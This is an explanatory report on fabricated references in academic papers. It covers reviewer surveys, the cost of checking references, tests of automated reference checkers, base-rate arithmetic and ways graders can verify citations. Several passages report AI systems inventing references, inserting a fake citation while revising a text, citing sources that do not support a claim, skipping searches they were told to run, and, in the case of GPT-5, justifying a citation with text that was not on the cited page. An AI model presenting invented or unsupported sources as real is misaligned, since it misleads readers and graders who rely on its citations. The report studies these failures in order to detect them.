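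Xu and colleagues see a sign of such exaggeration in two other answers. Among AI users, 86.7% claimed to verify references that an AI tool gives them, yet 41.5% of all respondents admitted pasting a reference from the internet without checking it. These answers don't really conflict, because someone can check every reference from a chatbot and still have once pasted an entry from a publisher's website unchecked.

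The finding that 80% of reviewers have never suspected a fake is also weaker evidence against reviewers than it seems. If 2% of submissions contain one, a reviewer who has read ten papers since chatbots became common has an 18% chance of having received an affected paper, and one who has read 20 has a 33% chance. A reviewer who would catch every fake might therefore never have suspected one, just like a reviewer who never looks.

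Many reviewers seem to regard checking references as someone else's job. Of the 94 respondents, 86 (91.5%) held authors primarily responsible for verifying references, and only three named reviewers. Respondents could choose only one answer, so they may still think reviewers have some duty to check. But 74.5% also considered peer review ineffective, or not very effective, at catching errors in references.

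Some people may also notice a fake and keep quiet. When Xu and colleagues asked what respondents do about a suspicious reference in a published paper, 48 of the 108 selected answers were either to ignore it or to check it privately and take no action. Reviewers may be more willing to speak up about a submission, since 60% of respondents said they would immediately reject one with more than five incorrect or fake references.

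### What it would cost to look

The conference papers that Xu and colleagues audited had about 39 references each. If checking that a reference exists takes two minutes, checking a whole paper takes about 78 minutes. Reviewers in a *BMJ* training trial spent an average of 109 to 117 minutes on a complete review, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials. Looking up every reference would lengthen a review by about 70%, and a reviewer with five papers would need another six and a half hours. Checking whether each source supports the claim it is cited for would take much longer.

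The two minutes are an assumption, and fabricated references take longer to check than real ones. One successful search confirms that a paper exists, but someone who finds nothing has to try other databases and spellings before concluding that it doesn't. Chatfield, a library worker quoted in *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*, said that some of ChatGPT's inventions had "tricked me for a good 10 minutes". The 16 people who checked Xu and colleagues' flagged references would have spent about an hour on each if they had worked full time for the month. They probably didn't work full time, but the software had already cleared the easy references, and at least two people checked each of the rest.

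Reviewers also get little in return for checking citations. If 2% of submissions contain a fake, a reviewer would have to spend 65 hours checking 50 papers, on average, to find one affected paper. Conferences don't usually pay for that time, and reviewers of the same paper would repeat each other's searches unless they agreed to divide the list.

Skipping the lookups may therefore be a reasonable choice for an individual reviewer. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes reviewers as judging plausibility, rigour and coherence from indirect signals, without repeating the experiments. Boudreau analysed 52 published experiments on peer review, rejects the view that it is highly ineffective, and considers it fairly reliable at filtering out unacceptable work. But judging plausibility is a poor way to detect a reference that a language model has invented.

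### Cues that mislead and cues that help

A reviewer who only glances at the reference list has to rely on cues, and familiar names are among the most misleading. Ansari gives the example of a NeurIPS paper that credits nine power engineers with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" in 2020. The nine did publish together that year, but under a different title and in a different venue. Another NeurIPS paper cites MuSR, a real test of reasoning in language models, but leaves out two authors, adds one who had no part in it, and gives the wrong conference. An expert in either field would recognise the names and might feel reassured.

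Correct formatting is weak evidence that a reference is real, because reference managers and language models both produce it automatically. Ansari considers fakes with a hijacked identifier the hardest to detect because their links work. Ansari rates partly corrupted references as hard to detect, wholly invented ones as easy, and unfilled placeholders as trivial. These ratings are the opinion of one person who already knew which references were fake.

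Yet all of them reached the published proceedings, including the ones that were easy to spot. One paper cites an article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another cites the benchmark by "Firstname Lastname". The second is visibly wrong even without a search. Unless the authors added that entry after review, either no reviewer read it or a reviewer complained and the complaint had no effect. This is good evidence that at least some fakes get through because nobody looks, although it doesn't show how many similar entries reviewers caught.

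People know what they have written, so they can often recognise a fake attributed to them immediately. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a pharmaceutical sciences paper that cited an article attributed to the site's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, that he had not written. Editors often choose reviewers from among the researchers a paper cites, so reviewers sometimes have this advantage too, but only for very few of the entries in any reference list.

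Bland surnames can also be a warning, as they were for the veterinary specialist, though many real researchers have them. LLRX's *How to Spot AI Hallucinations Like a Reference Librarian* reports that 31 of a client's 47 citations were fake. It argues that such references look "too right" because they match the claim perfectly, whereas real studies have usually measured something slightly different. A perfect match is a sensible reason to look a reference up, but it doesn't prove the reference is fake, since a well-chosen real source also matches the claim.

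Citations can also make an answer seem credible when nobody has checked them, which may be why public voters in the study of search chatbots seemed to reward irrelevant citations. Xu and colleagues point out that a fake citation can gain credibility over time, because later authors copy it and it begins to look well known.

### Rare targets

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists have found this in laboratory versions of airport baggage screening, where searchers who seldom see a weapon give up sooner and become more reluctant to report one. Fabricated references are usually very rare. In the survey papers that İlter audited, about 0.14% of references were fake, or one in 700. At 39 references per paper, a reviewer would read an average of 18 papers for each fake, and would often go longer without seeing one because the fakes are concentrated in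 a few papers. After a dozen clean bibliographies, a reviewer may feel that checking the next one is a waste of time.

Unlike an X-ray image, a reference can be looked up, which usually gives a clear answer however rare fakes are. Rarity should therefore mainly affect whether reviewers look and how readily they act on a vague suspicion, and have less effect on what they conclude after a search. Experiments in which half the items are fake, such as the one with abstracts, probably overstate how many fakes people would catch in ordinary work, where fakes are rarer.

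Fatigue may add to the problem. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy declined after about 30 judgments in a row, which is fewer than the number of references in a typical paper. But the evidence is limited, because their 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgments in total, so at most 43 people could have made 30 or more.

### People who looked

Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, discovered that 12 of a paper's 14 references didn't exist after a colleague wanted to read two of them. Retraction Watch reports that the colleague, a psychologist, couldn't find the two articles and asked her for help. Waite opened the journal issues in which they should have appeared and found different articles there. She then searched for the rest of the references.

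The paper, on mental health after bowel surgery, had appeared in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal. Its author said she had submitted the wrong draft, and that neither she, the reviewers nor the journal had noticed in time. She sent Retraction Watch a corrected list of 21 sources, but the site could verify only four. She then sent a third list, in which all 25 sources appeared to be real. Waite could understand one or two fakes being published but called 12 "a preposterous number".

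Waite didn't need to know anything about bowel surgery to find the fakes. She locates articles for a living, so she is better at this than most people, but Avianca's lawyers and the reporters who checked the MAHA report found fakes too. They all looked because they wanted to read the source or had a reason to doubt it, whereas a reviewer can finish a review without opening any of the references.

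The evidence favours "do not look", if looking means searching for the cited work. A reviewer who only reads the reference list, however attentively, would spot placeholders and a few suspicious names but probably cannot tell that most fakes are fake. The survey's "careful" reviewers may only be reading the list. If the seven in 30 who check references carefully had caught every fake they came across, the catch rate would be at least 23%, well above the 5% implied by the bioRxiv preprints. The two in 30 who frequently click DOI links would catch about 7%. The survey covers computer scientists and the preprints are in biology, so the comparison is only suggestive.

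Searching can also fail, and success stories can't show how often. *Nature*'s journalists could not settle every suspicious case by hand, and a search for the title alone misses invented co-authors. So *k* is probably high but below 1, and is likely lowest for chimeric references.

### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could estimate each part of the formula by giving reviewers manuscripts with seeded references, after confirming that all the other references are real. They would randomly assign the reviewers to four groups.

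| Instructions | Searching | What the catch rate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Review the paper as usual | Allowed | What reviewers catch now (*r*) |
| Some references may be fake | Forbidden | What close reading can catch (an upper estimate of *g*) |
| Some references may be fake | Allowed | What a warning achieves |
| Look up every reference, with paid time | Required | What looking can catch (*k*) |

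If reviewers miss fakes because they don't look, the group that has to look up every reference should catch far more than the group reviewing as usual. If they can't tell even after a search, both groups should do badly. If reviewers catch few fakes without searching but many when they search, asking them to read bibliographies more carefully would be close to useless. The group that gets only a warning matters most to conferences, because a warning is the easiest of these measures to adopt and NeurIPS has already tried it. Software that records which references reviewers open could measure *l* in the groups that are free to search.

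*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) used part of this design for plagiarism. Researchers in natural language processing were told to search actively for earlier work that resembled AI-generated research proposals and papers, whereas evaluators in previous studies had no reason to suspect plagiarism. The earlier evaluators were also different people working under different conditions, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of the instruction. Randomly assigning reviewers within one study to receive the instruction or not would isolate it.

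The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. With 100 reviewers per group and one planted fake reference per reviewer, the 95% interval would be about 2% to 11% for a catch rate of 5%, and 71% to 87% for a catch rate of 80%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% after a warning would take more than 400 reviewers per group. The material should include every kind of fake, especially real titles with the wrong authors. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every fake by flagging every reference.

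Getting informed consent is difficult because reviewers who know about the planted fakes will look for them. In Godlee's trial, however, reviewers who knew they were in a study found no more weaknesses than those who didn't. This suggests that researchers could ask for consent to a study of peer review without mentioning references, and explain the purpose afterwards.

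## How well do automated reference checkers work?

If reviewers miss fabricated references mainly because they don't look them up, software that looks up every reference should catch most of the fabricated ones. The best checkers do catch about 95% or more in their developers' own tests. But they also flag some real references, and in published papers, where fakes are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the fakes.

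### From a PDF to a verdict

A checker first has to find the reference list and split it into entries. This is easy when the author supplies a BibTeX file, which stores each part of a reference under its own label, but papers usually circulate as PDFs. A PDF records where characters sit on the page, not where one reference ends and the next begins. Entries run across columns, and words lose the spaces between them.

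The checker then divides each entry into fields, such as authors, title, venue, year and identifier. An error at this stage can make a real paper impossible to find. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) compared ways of extracting these fields for their checker, CiteTracer. Fixed rules extracted the authors correctly 85.6% of the time, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%.

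CiteTracer then searches for each reference, starting with the easiest sources. It looks in its own store of confirmed references, follows any link in the entry, queries eight scholarly databases, and finally searches the open web. It stops as soon as it has enough evidence that the reference is real. It checks about one reference every two seconds, so a paper with 40 references takes about 80 seconds, while a person would need an hour or more.

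The checker then compares the reference with the closest records it found. Some tools compare only titles, while others combine several fields into one score. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker on the website AtomGPT that calculates

*S* = 0.60*t* + 0.25*a* + 0.15*j*,

where *t*, *a* and *j* are the similarity of the title, authors and journal on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 "partial", and anything lower "likely hallucinated".

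The checker rated 66 of the 100 fabricated NeurIPS references that GPTZero had published as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and six as verified. Most of the fakes were detectable from their author names, which had an average similarity of 8 out of 100, compared with 62 for the titles. Yet the formula gives the title more than twice as much weight as the authors, and if the software can't read a field, it uses the title's score instead. A fake with a real title, one correct author out of three and no readable journal therefore gets 60 points for the title, 8.3 for the authors and 15 for the journal, and passes with 83.3. Two of the six missed fakes had exactly this score. The test included no real references, so a checker that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

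The last step is the verdict, and many tools return only "real" or "fake". But a failed search can mean that the work doesn't exist, that no database lists it, or that a database blocked the query. CiteTracer therefore has a third verdict for unresolved cases, such as an author cited as "Mike" whom the databases list as "Michael". *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a web link checker that returned "unknown" for 10–20% of the links in models' answers. Of 600 unknown links opened in a real browser, 89% were live or only blocked automated visitors, so counting them as fake would usually have been wrong.

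Finding a match doesn't always prove that a source exists, either. Xu and colleagues found a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips that is missing from the journal's own archive. It still has a Google Scholar entry because other papers cite it. A checker that relies on such entries would classify the article as real.

### How an audit found 939 phantoms and no fakes

In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models were "phantoms", which led to no identifiable work. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked the data and in November published a corrected version, which puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%.

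Most of the false alarms came from the software misreading the PDFs. When the space after a DOI was lost, the software treated the DOI and the next word as one identifier, which didn't resolve, and labelled the citation a hallucination. Of the 154 citations with "broken links", 116 had extra text attached to the DOI and 33 were missing part of it.

For the new audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the source files the authors had uploaded to arXiv and traced each of the 939 original phantoms back to them.

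| What the phantom turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A cited work that the new software confirmed | 652 |
| A real work with a faulty identifier, a non-academic source, or a reference the software could not check | 42 |
| A reference that İlter reviewed by hand and did not judge fabricated | 37 |
| No reference at all, probably a piece of a table, caption or broken line | 208 |

None of the 731 phantoms that İlter could trace was a fabricated reference. The original software had missed all 13 fabricated references in the corpus. Nine were in papers from which it had failed to extract any citations.

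Reading the source files fixed the false alarms, but the remaining fakes were still hard to find. Nine of the 13 were chimeric, and İlter had added an automatic author comparison to catch such cases. It flagged 67 references whose titles resembled a real work's but whose authors differed, including only two of the nine. Five others had titles so altered that the search no longer found the real work, which left no author list to compare. The software classed the last two as real papers with slightly different titles. Checking identifiers would not have been enough either, since two of the nine carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. İlter found them by reading the entries.

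This seems to contradict Neralla and colleagues, who found that author names were the best clue, but the two checkers use those names differently. AtomGPT's checker compares each reference with the nearest paper it can find, however unrelated, so a wholly invented reference gets an author score near zero. İlter's comparison could expose a chimeric reference only after the search had found the real paper that the reference was based on. Comparing author names therefore works well for confirming that a reference is wrong, but less well for identifying chimeric references with altered titles.

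İlter prepared the verdicts behind the new figure with the help of an AI model, and no second person checked them. The figure is also based on only 13 fakes, so its 95% interval runs from 0.08% to 0.25%, though even the top of that range is far below 17%. Source files aren't always available, and a publisher's structured data can be wrong too. The most common problem Denny and colleagues met was a mismatch between the reference data supplied by the publisher ACM and the reference printed in the paper.

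### Test results and what the tests contain

Two research teams have tested their own checkers, CiteAudit and CiteTracer, on large sets of real and fake references. CiteAudit, by Shi and colleagues, labels each reference real or fake. CiteTracer can also label a reference "unresolved", which counts in the table as neither a catch nor a false alarm.

| Checker and test set | Fakes caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
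|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, generated fakes | 2,428 of 2,500 (97.1%) | 136 of 3,586 (3.8%) |
| CiteAudit, fakes from real manuscripts | 444 of 467 (95.1%) | 149 of 2,889 (5.2%) |
| CiteTracer, altered references in BibTeX | 1,154 of 1,156 (99.8%) | 34 of 1,023 (3.3%) |
| CiteTracer, altered references in PDFs | 1,130 of 1,132 (99.8%) | 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) |
| CiteTracer, fakes from rejected submissions | 929 of 957 (97.1%) | Not tested |

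CiteAudit's overall accuracy was 96.6% on the generated set and 94.9% on the real one. CiteTracer identified the exact type of problem, or the lack of one, in 97.1% of the 2,450 references in its benchmark, 271 of which were deliberately ambiguous. It also flagged 929 of 957 fake references from submissions that two conferences had rejected, and marked the other 28 as unresolved.

The results are impressive, but the test sets make the checkers look better than they are in several ways. Li and colleagues took their real references from databases such as Crossref and DBLP, which CiteTracer searches, so it was unlikely to fail to find a real work. They made their fakes by changing one field of a real reference. In 361 of the 1,156, the only fault is a wrong year or a wrong minor detail such as the page numbers, which most studies would call an error, not a fabrication. Most of the 957 fakes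 come from ICLR 2026, where software flagged them before anyone confirmed them, so the test leaves out any fakes that the conference's software missed.

Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fakes are realistic because GPTZero's checker caught 72% of them, the same share it caught of naturally occurring fakes. But the real references in the two sets clearly differed. GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the real references in the generated set and 47% of those in the naturally occurring set. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set and 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second. A clean set of references can therefore make a checker's false alarm rate look much lower than it would be in use.

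The software version also matters. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that an earlier version of CiteAudit, built on a different model, caught all 467 real-world fakes with 100 false alarms. The current paper reports 23 misses and 149 false alarms.

The tools in an outside test performed much worse. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr ran five freely available checkers on 104 references from three documents, after verifying each reference by hand (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, 2026).

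| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even HalluCiteChecker, which raised the fewest false alarms, wrongly flagged 28% of the real references and missed almost half of the problem ones. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. Some had only a wrong DOI or publication status. The test did not include CiteAudit or CiteTracer, so nobody knows whether they would have done better on the same documents.

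Li and colleagues also tested Hallucinator. It caught 24% of their fakes and wrongly flagged 3% of the real references, compared with 88% and 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test. The tool concentrates on titles and authors, so a fake with only the year wrong would often pass. References in ordinary documents are also messier than database entries, which could lead to more false flags. An accuracy figure for a checker therefore means little without a description of the test set.

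### Asking a language model to judge

Xu and colleagues tested whether chatbots can tell if a reference is real without special software. They gave each of 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit of conference papers, one at a time. The average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The models correctly identified 30% of the valid references and 46% of the invalid ones. ERNIE, made by Baidu, did best at 56%, but only because it labelled all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones as invalid.

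These models may have been working from memory, because the team used the same doubtful search setting as in its test of invented references. The result is a good reason not to rely on a model's recall, but it is weak evidence of how well a model that searches would do.

Newer models did far better on Li and colleagues' BibTeX references. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6% of the real references. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 87% and wrongly flagged 2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 46% and wrongly flagged about 2%. Part of the improvement over the 13 older models could come from easier references. The material can matter a lot, as GPT-5.2 went from no false alarms on one set of references to 48% on another.

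Shi and colleagues also noticed that commercial chatbots don't reliably search even when told to, and that their evidence is hard to trace. A chatbot's verdict is much more useful with a link to the record, because a person can open it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A catch rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 3% are close to the best results above. What a flag from such a checker is worth depends on the base rate. In İlter's survey papers the base rate was 0.144%, so

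precision = (0.97 × 0.00144) / (0.97 × 0.00144 + 0.03 × 0.99856) ≈ 4.5%.

In the mental health reviews that GPT-4o wrote for Linardon's team, about 20% of the references were fake. At that rate,

precision = (0.97 × 0.20) / (0.97 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.80) ≈ 89%.

The next table shows the same checker's results on 10,000 references from different kinds of text. Zhao and colleagues estimated the 1.91% figure for social science preprints on SSRN.

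| Base rate | Fakes caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.144% (İlter's survey papers) | 14 | 300 | 4.5% |
| 1.91% (SSRN preprints) | 185 | 294 | 39% |
| 5% | 485 | 285 | 63% |
| 20% (GPT-4o's reviews) | 1,940 | 240 | 89% |

Xu and colleagues saw this effect with their own software. In a sample of its flags on references that models had written, 98% were correct, but on published conference papers only 739 of 2,530 flags (29%) were. Its false alarm rate on the published papers was only about 0.08% after the team had filtered out extraction errors, but with 2.2 million references to check, false alarms still outnumbered correct flags.

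False alarms become a bigger problem as audits grow. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (2026), an interview by 林, Maxim Topaz calls them the biggest technical difficulty in the *Lancet* audit of 97 million references. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced about 97,000 wrong flags, 24 times as many as the 4,046 references the team finally reported as fabricated. The team added a language model screening step and had people validate the results.

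For published papers, then, a flag is only a reason to check the reference. Flags are still very useful, because checking only the 314 flagged references in the first row of the table, instead of all 10,000, saves 97% of the work and misses less than one fake on average. But it would be a mistake to publish the 314 as a count of fakes or to reject papers because of them.

When a checker is run on unchecked AI output, most of its flags are right, and missed fakes matter more than false alarms. A report with 40 references and a 20% fabrication rate contains eight fakes on average. If the checker has a 97% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. The fakes it misses are likely to be the convincing ones, such as chimeric references. When a checker flags nothing, that is therefore less reassuring for a chatbot's bibliography than for a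 published paper's.

A low miss rate is also hard to prove. Xu and colleagues hand-checked 400 of the published references that their software had passed and found no fakes. That result is consistent with none of the passed references being fake, but also with up to about 0.75% being fake, which would be more than 16,000 in the whole collection. Since the software could have missed far more fakes than the 739 they found, we can learn almost nothing from this sample about what share of fakes it catches.

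Models can also run a checker on their own answers. When the link-checking tool's developers gave it to three models, the share of broken links in the models' answers fell from between 5% and 16% to under 2%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. As more models check themselves before answering, fabricated references should become rarer in AI output, and a flag from an outside checker will become less likely to be right.

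### Software first, then people

ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and used software to narrow down what people had to check. In *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, ICLR's programme chairs write that the software extracted the references and looked for them in several databases and on the web. They report that it had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged papers with non-English titles that the authors had translated into English.

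The chairs therefore never rejected a paper based on the software's results alone. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a group of submissions, looked at the flagged references first. The programme chairs then checked all of them again by hand, so that at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. They rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference and gave authors a way to appeal.

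According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000 for checking by hand. Looking up all 700,000 at two minutes each would have taken about 23,000 hours. If three people each spent ten minutes on every flagged citation, the checking would take 4,500 hours in total, which is still a lot of work for volunteers.

The chairs declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many papers they rejected for this reason, but CiteTracer's test set includes 807 fabricated references from 647 of the rejected papers. Those papers make up 3.3% of all submissions and roughly two thirds of the approximately 1,000 that the chairs said had flagged citations. If the 807 are all the fakes people confirmed, about 9% of the 9,000 flags were correct. The true share is probably higher, since one fake was enough to reject a paper and nobody needed to confirm the rest.

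Journal editors can do something similar with iThenticate, which many journals already use to detect plagiarism. The software compares a submission with published text, including other papers' bibliographies. A real reference has often appeared in earlier papers, so an entry that matches only partly, or in an unusual way, stands out. Alison Johnston, the editor who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month over fake references, uses the software to find suspicious entries and then checks them by hand. The method probably has trouble with real papers that nobody has cited before, and it would tend to pass a fake that other authors have already copied.

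In both cases people have to clear the false alarms, which affect some authors more than others. Databases cover English-language journals better than regional journals in other languages, and they often lack theses and workshop papers. Naddaf and Quill's team couldn't settle 13 of the 100 most suspicious publications they checked, and some of those 13 cited regional journals in languages other than English. Authors who cite such work are more likely to face an accusation, so ICLR's appeals were necessary.

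False alarms are easiest to clear before review begins, because the author usually has the source and can send a link. Denny and colleagues recommend tools that explain each flag and return it to the author before review. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 66 of 94 researchers strongly supported automatic reference checks when authors submit a paper, and three opposed them.

The check also has to come after the last edit. Topaz told 林 that the idea for the *Lancet* audit came from a commentary that Topaz had polished with a chatbot. Topaz knew that chatbots invent references and had checked every one in the commentary. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned a reference, which turned out to be a fake that the chatbot had added.

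## How should a grader check references, and how many?

A reference checker can narrow a long list to a few suspects, but a person still has to decide whether each one is fake. Graders of AI answers may not have a checker, and looking up every reference in a long report can take more than an hour. They need a quick routine for checking a single reference and a sensible way to choose which references to check.

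### Checking one reference

The first three steps below make up the existence check, and the fourth is the support check.

| Step | What it exposes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the exact title in quotation marks | Wholly invented works | Real titles with the wrong authors |
| 2. Open the DOI or other identifier | Identifiers that lead nowhere or to another work | Fakes with the correct identifier of the work they distort |
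| 3. Compare the authors, venue and year with the record | Chimeric references | Accurate references that don't support the claim |
| 4. Find the passage that supports the claim | Unsupported citations | Sources that make the claim but are wrong |

In the first step, LLRX recommends also checking the journal's own website. This is worth the extra minute because Google Scholar lists some papers that don't exist.

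A reference with a faulty identifier may still be real. In the survey papers that İlter audited, 41 references to real works had faulty identifiers, about three times the number of fabricated references. In 30 of the 41, the identifier led to a different work. The computing publisher ACM also displays codes beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs, but these never work because nobody has registered them.

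The third step has to allow for honest differences, since a preprint can get a new title, venue and year when a journal publishes it. Author names are a better test, but they can also be wrong for innocent reasons. One survey credits a 2023 *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A." The feature's illustrator was Paweł Jońca, so İlter suspects that a database picked up the wrong credit and counts the entry as an error rather than a fabrication.

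### A fake whose link works

*Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey of research on text that mixes languages, contains a chimeric reference that passes the second step. The printed entry has no identifier, but İlter found a working arXiv number in the survey's source file. The number belongs to a real paper, *CodeMixBench* by Sheokand and Sawant (2025), which tests how well models write code when the instructions mix two languages.

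| | The survey's reference | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | CodeMixBench: A new benchmark for generating code from code-mixed prompts | CodeMixBench: Evaluating Large Language Models on Code Generation with Code-Mixed Prompts |
| Authors | Mehak Sheokand, Sparsh Kumar, Akshat Kumar | Manik Sheokand, Parth Sawant |
| Venue | ICON, a conference in India | arXiv preprint |
| Year | 2025 | 2025 |

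İlter found no publication with the survey's version of the title, but a search for that title will probably bring up the real paper, and a grader in a hurry may assume that only the subtitle has changed. The identifier seems to confirm this, because it opens a paper on the right subject called CodeMixBench. Even the support check could succeed, since the real paper may well say what the survey cites it for.

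The author names show that the reference is fake. It leaves out Parth Sawant, gets Manik Sheokand's first name wrong and adds two people who had no part in the paper. The same two people are listed elsewhere in the survey's bibliography as co-authors of a machine translation paper that İlter could not trace. A grader who finds one fake should therefore search the rest of the bibliography for the same invented names.

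Another reference in İlter's audit has the correct arXiv number for *Self-Refine*, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. But the reference lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. The addition sounds right because Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), who wrote the real paper, tested the method on GPT-4.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search can be much weaker evidence of fabrication in a published survey than in a bibliography written by a model. In the published surveys that İlter checked, 138 references still had no match after a second automatic search, but İlter judged only seven of them to be fabricated. Another 56 were real papers, and 57 were blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar material that scholarly databases often omit. Most of the rest were real works whose entries the software had damaged during extraction.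 In Naser's audit of references written by models, only about 10% of those that the software had classed as non-existent turned out to be real.

Neither result justifies treating "not found" as "fabricated". A grader should have positive evidence before calling a reference fake. The best evidence, when the journal issue or conference proceedings named in the reference is available, is that the work isn't in it. It's also strong evidence if parts of the reference belong to different real works, or if the supposed author denies writing the work.

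A reference is unresolved if the grader could not complete the search because a database was down, the journal has no online archive, or the work is a thesis or regional publication that no index covers. A reference whose link won't open is often unresolved too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 99.7% of pages that returned error code 403 to an automated visitor were live in a real browser.

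An unresolved reference shouldn't earn credit for good sourcing or count as a fabrication. If a human author supplied it, the grader can ask for a copy. Asking a model for one is unreliable because the model may invent the copy too, as happened in Mata. A grader reporting a fabrication rate can give two figures, one counting the unresolved references as real and the other counting them as fake. İlter's rate would rise from 0.14% to 0.19% if all four unresolved references were fabricated.

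### Does the source support the claim?

Unsupported citations are common even in papers written by people. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 claims in the medical literature with their cited sources. They estimate that 16.9% of the claims misreported the source in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented it. They found no improvement over time. In a typical minor error, a paper referred to 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

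Error rates differ greatly between studies, partly because some studies divide the number of wrong claims by the number of sources instead of the number of claims. This gives a higher rate when authors cite the same source several times, as they often do. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* recalculated the rate for original research articles and found about 24 errors per 100 sources, although only 14.5% of the claims were wrong.

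AI agents with search tools now seem to cite the wrong paper far more often than they cite one that doesn't exist. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave agents unsolved biomedical research questions and collected 4,863 citations from their answers. Only 0.7% of the identifiers did not lead to a real paper. A language model judged that 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim, and a model from a different family put the figure at 10.6%. No medical experts checked these verdicts.

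In one answer, an agent wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective, but the identifier it gave for the source belonged to an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right and the agent had named the correct trial in the text, so an expert who already knew the trial might have accepted the citation without opening it.

Quotations make a support check quicker, but they can leave out part of the evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation from a medical guideline. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. Nearly all of Opus 5's other claims had partial support. When Zhang and colleagues looked for better quotations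 in the guideline sections Opus 5 had read, its share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of its claims were therefore consistent with the guidelines, but a grader who read only the quotations could not have known that.

An exact quotation can also come with a poor reading of the source. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code quoted the articles perfectly, while Google's NotebookLM altered the wording in 7 of 101 quotations. But the tools misclassified between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that mention the plume only in passing, labelling them as substantial discussions of it. When NotebookLM wrote a review of the articles, it attributed to one of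 them a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

A language model can get the support check wrong by inventing supporting text. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested this with legal citations altered to point to the wrong page. GPT-5 accepted one that pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City, with the justification that the page explicitly stated a legal principle about misrepresentation. For about two thirds of the altered citations that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, its justification relied on text that was not on the page.

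Automatic checkers also disagree with one another. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five of them on the same AI answers and got rates of unsupported citations from about 3% to about 18%. Much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. The strictest checker accepted only 25% of the claims that people had already labelled as supported. A rate of unsupported citations therefore means little without a description of how it was measured. It's also too early to say whether AI agents cite more or less accurately than people, because the human and AI studies used different judges and definitions.

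A grader can make the support check more reliable by writing down the sentence or table that supports each claim, with its page number. If there is nothing to write down, the citation is unsupported. Al Kalbani and colleagues suggest asking the AI tool for a table of quotations and page numbers, because a simple script can then confirm that each quotation is genuine. The grader still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

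### How many references to check

Suppose that a report has *N* references, *k* of which are fabricated, and a grader checks *n* of them at random. There are C(*N*, *n*) equally likely ways to choose the *n* references, and C(*N* − *k*, *n*) of these contain no fakes. The chance that the sample contains at least one fake is therefore

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

For example, if two of 40 references are fake and the grader checks five, the first fake has a 35/40 chance of going unchecked. If it does, the second has a 34/39 chance. Both go unchecked 76% of the time, so the grader has a 24% chance of checking at least one.

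| Fakes among 40 references | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 20 | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 38 |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 76% | 31 |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 94.7% | 21 |
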